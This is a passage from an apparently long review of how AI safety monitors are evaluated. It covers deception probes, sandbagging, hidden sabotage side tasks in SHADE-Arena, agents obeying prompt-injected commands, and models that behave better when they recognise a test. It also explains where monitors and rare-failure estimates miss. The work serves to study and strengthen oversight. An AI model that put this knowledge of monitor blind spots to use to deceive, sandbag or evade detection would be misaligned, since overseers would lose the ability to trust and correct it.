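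Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses that the model had written. The original instruction pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement pair raised it to 0.721.

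Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from 23 instruction pairs aimed at types of deception such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average by 0.108, to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because each probe was chosen after all of them had been scored on that dataset. Matched probes reportedly also often beat the original on synthetic data when the type of deception was known in advance, but a developer would need to know the type to choose the matching probe.

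Results varied widely around these averages. Even the original pair reached an AUROC of 0.984 on lies told on explicit instruction. On lies about known facts under pressure, its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually scored the honest answer as more deceptive, and the best matched probe reached only 0.697. On sandbagging, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported strong results, the original pair reached 0.518 and the best matched pair reached 0.657.

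Probes trained on examples from the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations therefore contained enough information to separate the responses, but the probes trained on staged pairs did not use it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and similarly finds that they differ most in their training data.

### Four kinds of lie

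*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models. The table shows the results for a logistic probe about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for a probe that was trained on half of the same dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question.

| The lie | AUROC | Recall | AUROC when trained on the same kind of lie |
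|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about itself, such as being human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, a secret it was trained to keep | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

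A tester who tried only the first kind would have reported almost perfect recall. For the last kind, a randomly chosen honest answer scored higher than a randomly chosen lie 87% of the time.

The third row shows why recall on dishonest examples should be read alongside results on honest ones. Every lie that the probe flags scores higher than every honest answer it doesn't flag, so the AUROC must be at least the recall multiplied by the share of honest answers left unflagged. With an AUROC of 0.31 and a recall of 76%, that share is at most about 41%. The probe therefore flagged at least about 59% of the honest answers, so its 76% recall doesn't show that it detects lies well.

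Moustafa and colleagues also tried more flexible probes, which helped only in some cases. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead restricted which parts of the activations a probe could use. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions in which the training activations varied most, then searched for the few on which a probe trained on role-play would work best in each new setting.

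Using the chosen directions instead of all the activations raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 for reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging. These gains are possible in principle, but a developer could not run the same search beforehand because it used labelled examples from the new settings. Choosing the directions that the role-play probe already relied on most gave no real improvement over using all the activations.

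Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judge whether the difference between them would carry over to other settings. Using the 19 directions it rated best gave 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. They used one model and one training set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from limiting probes to the main directions that distinguish the roles a model can play.

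### Unprompted lies and borrowed text

A deployed model that deceives its user will often do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction. A probe trained on instructed lies perfectly separated other instructed lies from honest answers, but its AUROC on spontaneous lies was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies also detected instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

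Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones. Alternatively, a language model may have labelled the spontaneous answers less tidily, which kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. Either way, the perfect score on instructed lies did not predict the drop.

A second difference is whether the monitored model wrote the training examples itself. Researchers call text from that model on-policy and text from people or other models off-policy. The blue-whale sentence is off-policy because the researchers supplied it as the model's response. Off-policy examples are easy to reuse across models, but they may produce different activations than when a model generates a lie itself.

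*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares detectors trained on-policy and off-policy. On prompted lies, their AUROCs were between 0.90 and 1.00. On spontaneous lies, the off-policy detectors for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.54 and 0.53, and the on-policy detectors scored 0.61 and 0.72. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one.

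On-policy training helped, but whether someone had prompted the lie mattered much more. The paper doesn't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. That caution is fair, but it offers less reassurance to anyone who had planned to rely on the detector's score on prompted lies.

The best evidence in favour of staged training data comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model should know is false. For about three-quarters of the transcripts, they took examples from existing datasets and added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with an honest or dishonest reply. Nearly all the text was off-policy, meaning that the monitored models had not generated it themselves.

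The researchers tested the probes on agents doing a legitimate job in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for sabotage. In some runs the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Performance improved as they added training data.

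A further test showed that the probe doesn't just detect suspicious text. It used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal that only one of them had, in transcripts with the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and at a threshold set on familiar data it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting.

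These results show that a probe trained on varied, artificial data can work on quite different staged tests, but they are weaker as an estimate of recall on real sabotage. The 700 SHADE-Arena runs came from only 14 scenarios, so even if the probe had caught the side task in all 14, the upper limit on the share of scenarios it would miss is 19%. On a second benchmark, BashArena, which had 628 main tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.980, but the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. A developer facing an unknown kind of sabotage wouldn't know which specific question to ask. The agent in both benchmarks also misbehaved because someone had told it to.

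As with jailbreaks, a probe can have a high AUROC on staged deception but low recall at a low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects an agent falsifying its work. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed Gemini's text. The probe therefore relied on signs of deception that GLM could detect in the transcript, which may differ from those in Gemini's own activations.

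### Reading an injected command and obeying it

In staged examples, two different properties can also explain the same label. Tests of prompt injection usually include a planted command in the dangerous cases but not in the harmless ones. A monitor can then score well by detecting the command, even if it can't predict whether the agent will obey it.

In Sinha's AgentDojo runs with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe detected planted commands better than it detected unsafe actions. The agent read a planted command and acted unsafely in 141 cases, read one and behaved safely in 99, and met no planted command in 40. Sinha trained the probe to distinguish the unsafe cases from all the others. It perfectly separated the 99 safe cases with a command from the 40 without one (AUROC 1.000), though both groups had the same training label. Its AUROC was only 0.629 when separating the 141 unsafe cases from the 99 in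 which the agent read a command but behaved safely.

Adding more clean cases would greatly raise this probe's AUROC without improving the probe. If it also ranks every unsafe case above every clean one, its overall AUROC on Sinha's data is (99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1) / 139 = 0.74. With 10,000 clean cases instead of 40, the overall AUROC would be 0.996. Ordinary traffic is almost all clean cases, so testing the probe on a realistic mix would hide that it barely predicts the agent's behaviour.

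Retraining only on cases with a planted command fixed much of this. For predictions made before the agent acted, the AUROC of the same type of probe rose from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached the 0.853 reported above. A trained classifier that used only the visible text reached 0.855, so the activations offered no advantage here. The same method gave 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B.

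With the original training method, the probe on OLMo picked up both the presence of a command and the agent's response to it. The probe on Mistral learned to predict obedience but ranked safe cases with a command below clean ones. A developer can't assume that a staged dataset will teach the same thing to probes on different models.

Either kind of monitor may be useful. A filter for incoming email, for example, should detect the planted command. But a test of whether a monitor catches an agent misbehaving has to include cases where the agent received the same command and did not follow it.

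### Whether a staged case is the real thing

It can be hard to tell whether a provoked example of deception is really deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons.

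One problem with staged examples is that behaviour that looks deceptive may be a trained reflex. In one example, a model learned to favour certain nationalities when summarising loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed this. The model may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have acquired a habit. To find out which, researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts to what the other party believes.

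Role-play is also ambiguous, because a model told to act as a dishonest trader may be following instructions in a story without intending to mislead anyone. Sometimes a prompt also changes what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest in the new context.

Such mislabelled examples can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. A probe that detects role-play could seem to have excellent recall, while a perfect detector of strategic deception could score badly if many of the test examples are reflexive responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions, but this leaves out misleading statements that are true. Smith and colleagues think this approach helps but still requires evidence about what the model believes.

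A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Provoked examples then include only the misbehaviour that occurs when the model doesn't notice the test or doesn't adjust to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and whether results from its fixed tests hold outside them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

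A clean test result is more reassuring when a dangerous model would be unlikely to get one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and an assessment always clears safe models. If it clears dangerous models half the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 5%. If it clears one dangerous model in 20, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raise this problem about Anthropic's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident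 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

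## Estimating failure probabilities too small to sample

Staged examples show how often a monitor misses attacks somebody has thought to write. Another approach is to specify a distribution of inputs, D, and estimate the probability that an input drawn from it causes some event, even if the event is too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size. The event can be anything a program can check. For a monitor, it could be "dangerous and below the threshold".

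Plain sampling cannot estimate the probability of an event much rarer than one in n inputs, where n is the sample size. The sample will usually contain no cases, so the 3/n bound is the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem. It tests methods for estimating the probability that a small language model's top prediction for the next token is one particular, unlikely token. Like the studies that followed, it measures rare model outputs, not a monitor's misses.

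### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution that makes the event common, then corrects for the switch. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under D, and q(x) its probability under the second distribution. The tester draws n inputs from q, runs the model on each, and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that caused the event)

The average is right for the same reason as when developers reweight logged data, provided that q can produce every input that causes the event. Here, though, the tester is not limited to the inputs in a log.

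Suppose the event happens when one particular token comes first and another comes second, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance under D. The true probability is one in a million. The tester raises both chances to one half. About a quarter of the draws then cause the event, and each of these gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The estimate therefore averages 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million. With 100 draws, the standard error is about 17% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 33 million draws to reach the same standard error.

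Now suppose a second pair of tokens, unknown to the tester, also causes the event, and that this pair appears in the third and fourth positions with a probability of one in a million. The true probability of the event is then two in a million, but almost every set of 100 draws will miss the second pair and give an estimate near one in a million. About one set in 40,000 will give an estimate of around 0.04, which is 20,000 times too high and brings the long-run average up to the right value.

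In a typical set of draws, every one that causes the event also has the same weight, so nothing looks wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that failures q rarely produces can make the true variance enormous while the effective sample size calculated from the observed weights stays high.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing q. Their gradient method measures how much each possible token at each position raises the target token's score on average, then makes the tokens that raise it more likely. It treats positions independently, so it can't represent tokens that matter only in combination, such as a repeated token. Their random-walk method can represent these combinations because it works with whole inputs. It proposes replacing one token at a time, and accepts or rejects each proposal so that inputs with a high score for the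 target come up more often. They adapted the proposals from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the event, so it can fail in the same cases as red-teaming. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

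Activation extrapolation looks for a similar shortcut in neural networks. It fits a distribution to the activations or scores that ordinary inputs produce, and reads the event's probability off the tail. The simplest version records how far the target token's score falls short of the highest score on each sampled input, fits a normal curve to those shortfalls, and calculates how often the shortfall would vanish. (Extreme-value theory offers other curves, fitted to the highest observed scores.)

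Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, uses the activations just before the model converts them into token scores. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and keep the n lists of activations.
2. Rescale, or "whiten", the lists so that every direction varies equally and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the direction of the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model output the target token.
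4. Split each list into its part along that direction, *a*, and everything else, *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, which gives n² artificial lists, and calculate the share that would produce the target token.

A sample of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations of *a* and *b*. Sorting the *a* values makes it possible to count the successes without checking every combination. Suppose the event needs an unusual *a* and an unusual *b*, each of which occurs in one input in 10,000. The sample will contain about 6.6 of each, giving about 43 successful combinations, or 10⁻⁸ of the total. If the two parts are independent, that is the right answer, even though the original 65,536 inputs would almost certainly have contained no case of the event.

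Whitening guarantees only that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. Suppose each is a single number, and the two always match in size but have independent signs. They are uncorrelated, but whenever *a* is among its highest 1 in 10,000 values, *b* has a 50% chance of being among its own. The true probability that both are this high is 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times the estimate of 1 in 100 million that assumes independence. QLD also gains nothing from the extra combinations if the event depends on *a* alone.

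### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score that rises towards the event. If L₁ to L₈ are increasing levels of that score, and the event is reaching L₈, then

P(reach L₈) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ given L₁) × … × P(reach L₈ given L₇)

Eight levels with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁸ = 0.00000001. To estimate the factors, a tester can

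1. draw 1,000 inputs from D and score them
2. set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach
3. discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again
4. change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the event, then multiply the surviving fractions.

The random changes must keep the population representative of the inputs that D would produce above that level. If they also made the copies fully independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 27%. But errors multiply across levels, so a method that found 0.08 instead of 0.1 at every level would give a final estimate about six times too low. The population may also never reach some kinds of failure, if every series of small changes leading to them drops below the current level.

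### Tokens with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and capital letters after the words "He screamed:". They chose the tokens in each input independently, so the "English" inputs are strings of unrelated words.

The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. The test used up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

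Their loss depends only on R, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = R − ln R − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, an estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The best constant, a single guess for all the tokens, is a proxy for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
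|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD at every model size, and fitting a normal curve was barely better than guessing a constant. The gradient method got worse as the models grew. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens.

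Even the best results were rough. A method would get the random walk's loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model if every estimate were 11 times too high, or nearly four times too low. The random walk's loss on that model ranged from 0.55 on one input distribution to 2.30 on another.

QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling, so its main problem was the independence assumption rather than a shortage of data. However, QLD can reuse one set of samples for every target token, while importance sampling must be rerun for each.

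### Zero estimates and the cost of an underestimate

Those figures make importance sampling look more accurate than it is. It often estimated a probability of exactly zero because it had found no input that produced the token, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody could make this adjustment in practice, because it requires true probabilities, which are unknown.

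They propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

loss = P^(α−2) × ∫ |u − P| / (u + ε)^α du, with u running over the values between P and E

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when E is zero. The factor in front makes the same relative error produce about the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. α controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. At α = 2 with ε at zero, the formula reduces to the loss Wu and Hilton used.

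Parulekar and Liu also built a splitting method that works on activations. Activations suit splitting better than text because they can be changed by tiny amounts, whereas changing a single word can have a large effect. The method whitens 65,536 lists of activations from ordinary inputs and fits a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t, to them. It then moves a population of 2,000 lists towards activations that would produce the target token, keeping about 40% at each level. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ therefore takes about 20 levels.

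They reran the benchmark without adjusting anyone's estimates, and with a bug in the original QLD code fixed. These are the average losses:

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, gradient | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
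| Splitting on activations | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last. Its losses depend heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. With the ε used for α = 1.5, an estimate of zero produces a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

Whether QLD or splitting does better depends on α. QLD's estimates are generally too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates centre more closely on the true values but vary more, and a few are far too low. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a thousandfold error is about 59 in either direction. At α = 2, it is about 6 for an overestimate and nearly 1,000 for an underestimate, so a few severe underestimates can largely determine the average penalty.

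A developer who mainly fears false reassurance might therefore prefer QLD, although it leads at α = 2 largely because that setting favors high estimates. Estimating 10⁻⁵, the top of the tested range, for every token would never give a loss above about 8.2 at that setting, and would have beaten every method in the table on the two larger models.

Splitting's worst errors seem to come from the distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations. In a small test on hexadecimal strings, with 12 target tokens, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with their usual fit, compared with 0% with heavier tails and 92% with a normal distribution. The estimate thus depends on the shape of a tail that ordinary samples barely reach. The sampler can also produce activations that don't correspond to any actual text.

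The comparison between the two methods is also less certain than it appears from the table. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the "true" value is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5, although it still did better when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate of safety.

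### Larger models and whole responses

Later work goes beyond tiny models and single tokens. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a rare output. They fine-tune a copy of the model to produce such outputs more often, penalising it for straying too far from the original, and use the copy as q.

One test of the method involved estimating the probability that GPT-2 Small would use a particular word or word fragment somewhere in 50 tokens of output. The true probability was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of it 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Even counting fine-tuning, the method was about 950 times as efficient. On Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, it needed about 1,400 samples for ten-token outputs, compared with 135 million for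 plain sampling.

The gains were smaller for more complicated events. For events that required three particular tokens in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient as plain sampling once fine-tuning was included, and it was less efficient than plain sampling for the less rare events. Fine-tuning also needs a signal that points towards the event, which here was the probability of the target tokens. Yang and colleagues stress that the signal must favour every important way the event can happen, because their penalty can't recover the ways it leaves out. Nobody has a signal that does this for an unknown kind of attack.

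Search can also fail to find any examples of a rare event. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the random-walk method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found none for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts splitting to text that a model is still writing. At intervals, the method groups partial responses by how likely they look to become harmful, using the model's activations early on and a harm score later. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

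On a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, they estimated the probability of a toxic story after an innocent opening, which was actually about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time, while one version of their method did so in 2.9% of runs. Its estimates averaged 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but their standard deviation was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, so a single run was still unreliable. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, but the events in their main results had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, which plain sampling can estimate.

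Their most useful result for monitoring came from changing the definition of the event after sampling. They lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and estimated the new probability from the old samples. Two methods that had concentrated their sampling on the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. One of them, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), steers a model's activations to make harmful answers more common. Estimates from weighted ensemble sampling were off by at most 14%. Raising a monitor's threshold widens the event "dangerous and below the threshold" in the same way, so importance samples collected at the old threshold may contain few of the dangerous inputs that the monitor newly misses.

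### From rare outputs to missed attacks

To estimate how often a monitor misses dangerous inputs, developers would first have to specify the input distribution D, but attackers do not draw their prompts from any distribution developers have specified. *SCARCE* (2026) at least makes the choice of D explicit. It uses splitting to estimate the probability of jailbreaks across a whole fleet under a stated threat model.

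If no input is more than a thousand times as likely in deployment as under D, then by the density-ratio bound, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under D implies a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ in deployment. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest making D wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when its input resembles its training data.

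Because so many texts are possible, a wide D gives each one a tiny probability. If D picks 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. An attacker who always sends that prompt makes the ratio about 10⁹⁴, and no realistic estimate would be small enough to give a useful guarantee.

Defining the event also requires an automatic test for danger. Wu and Hilton point out that another language model could provide one, for instance by judging whether code contains bugs. But suppose that dangerous misses have a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the judge wrongly labels one in a million harmless inputs dangerous. About 99% of the cases it flags would then be false positives. Importance sampling and splitting would concentrate on these false positives, because both methods search for whatever the judge labels dangerous.

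Estimating recall requires knowing both how often misses occur among all inputs and how often dangerous inputs occur. The miss rate, which is one minus recall, is the probability that an input is dangerous and scores below the threshold, divided by the probability that it is dangerous. If those probabilities are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, the monitor misses 10% of dangerous inputs. A tenfold error in the first probability alone, which would be respectable by the standards of these experiments, could make the miss rate appear as low as 1% or as high as 100%.

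## Forecasting the worst case from the highest observed scores

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a failure happens by producing it many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead from prompts on which the model usually behaves well. Suppose a model refuses one request 99 times in 100 and another 999,999 times in a million. It would probably pass a single test of either, but it is 10,000 times as likely to fail on the first. How the highest failure probability grows as testers add prompts may indicate how high it will be in a far larger deployment.

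### A line through the top ten scores

For each test prompt, let p be the probability that the model's response is harmful. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score

s = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score is −1.53 when p is 1%, 0.37 when p is 50% and 2.25 when p is 90%. It has no upper limit, so a line extended through the scores never implies a probability above 100%.

Let S be the share of prompts that score above s. To forecast the worst of n deployment prompts from m test prompts, developers

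1. score the test prompts and keep the ten highest scores
2. estimate S for the *i*-th highest score as i/(m + 1)
3. fit a straight line to log S against s
4. extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score there and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line is log S = −4s − 13. For one prompt in a thousand, log S is −6.9, which gives s = −1.52 and a p of about 1%. For one in a million, log S is −13.8, which gives s = 0.20 and a p of about 44%. So a test of 1,000 prompts might find nothing much worse than 1%, while the line forecasts that a deployment of a million will include a prompt that gets a harmful response almost half the time. Even if the line is exactly right, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the million prompts exceeds 44%.

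The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distribution families. For the Gumbel family, log S becomes nearly straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to belong to that family by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how language models improve regularly as training grows. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the line fits.

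The same line can forecast the chance of at least one harmful response anywhere in a deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of a million prompts had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, at least one would be almost certain.

### Measuring the probability for a single prompt

The method needs p for every test prompt, and p may be tiny. Jones and colleagues mostly replaced it with the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful fact. This probability takes a single pass through the model to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same answer.

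*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows that testing a model with one response per question can miss harmful answers it gives only rarely. The paper tested five open models on 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When its answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must be lower than that, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the questions, but this doesn't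 rule out such a rate on the other models' answers.

Importance sampling from a steered version of the model needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated sampling to get the same results, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The probabilities depended heavily on wording. Another model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one question, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

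The researchers also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was an easy test, since the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. It was easier still if they split the rewordings individually at random, because nearly every question would then have had versions in both groups.

### How accurate the forecasts were

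The main test by Jones and colleagues covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract information about it. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the test scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

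| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the line's 72%, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

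Forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test that came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They used at most 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst case among at most 10,000 deployment prompts, and the forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.5. When the worst test prompt produced the term less than 50% of the time and the worst deployment prompt produced it more than 50% of the time, the forecast was also above 50% in three out of four cases.

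In another test, which involved no attackers, Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The researchers forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or shutdown-resisting answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of these prompts. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the normal curve. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

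None of these forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, because that is only slightly further on a logarithmic scale. But the top ten scores from 1,000 prompts cover frequencies from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, a single order of magnitude. A forecast for one in a million already extends the line fitted to those scores by three times the range of the data. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same generator, and Jones and colleagues leave changes in the kind of prompt to later work.

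### A kind of prompt that the test set lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two assumptions that the forecast depends on. The tail must stay straight as far as the deployment scale, and the test set must contain the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment.

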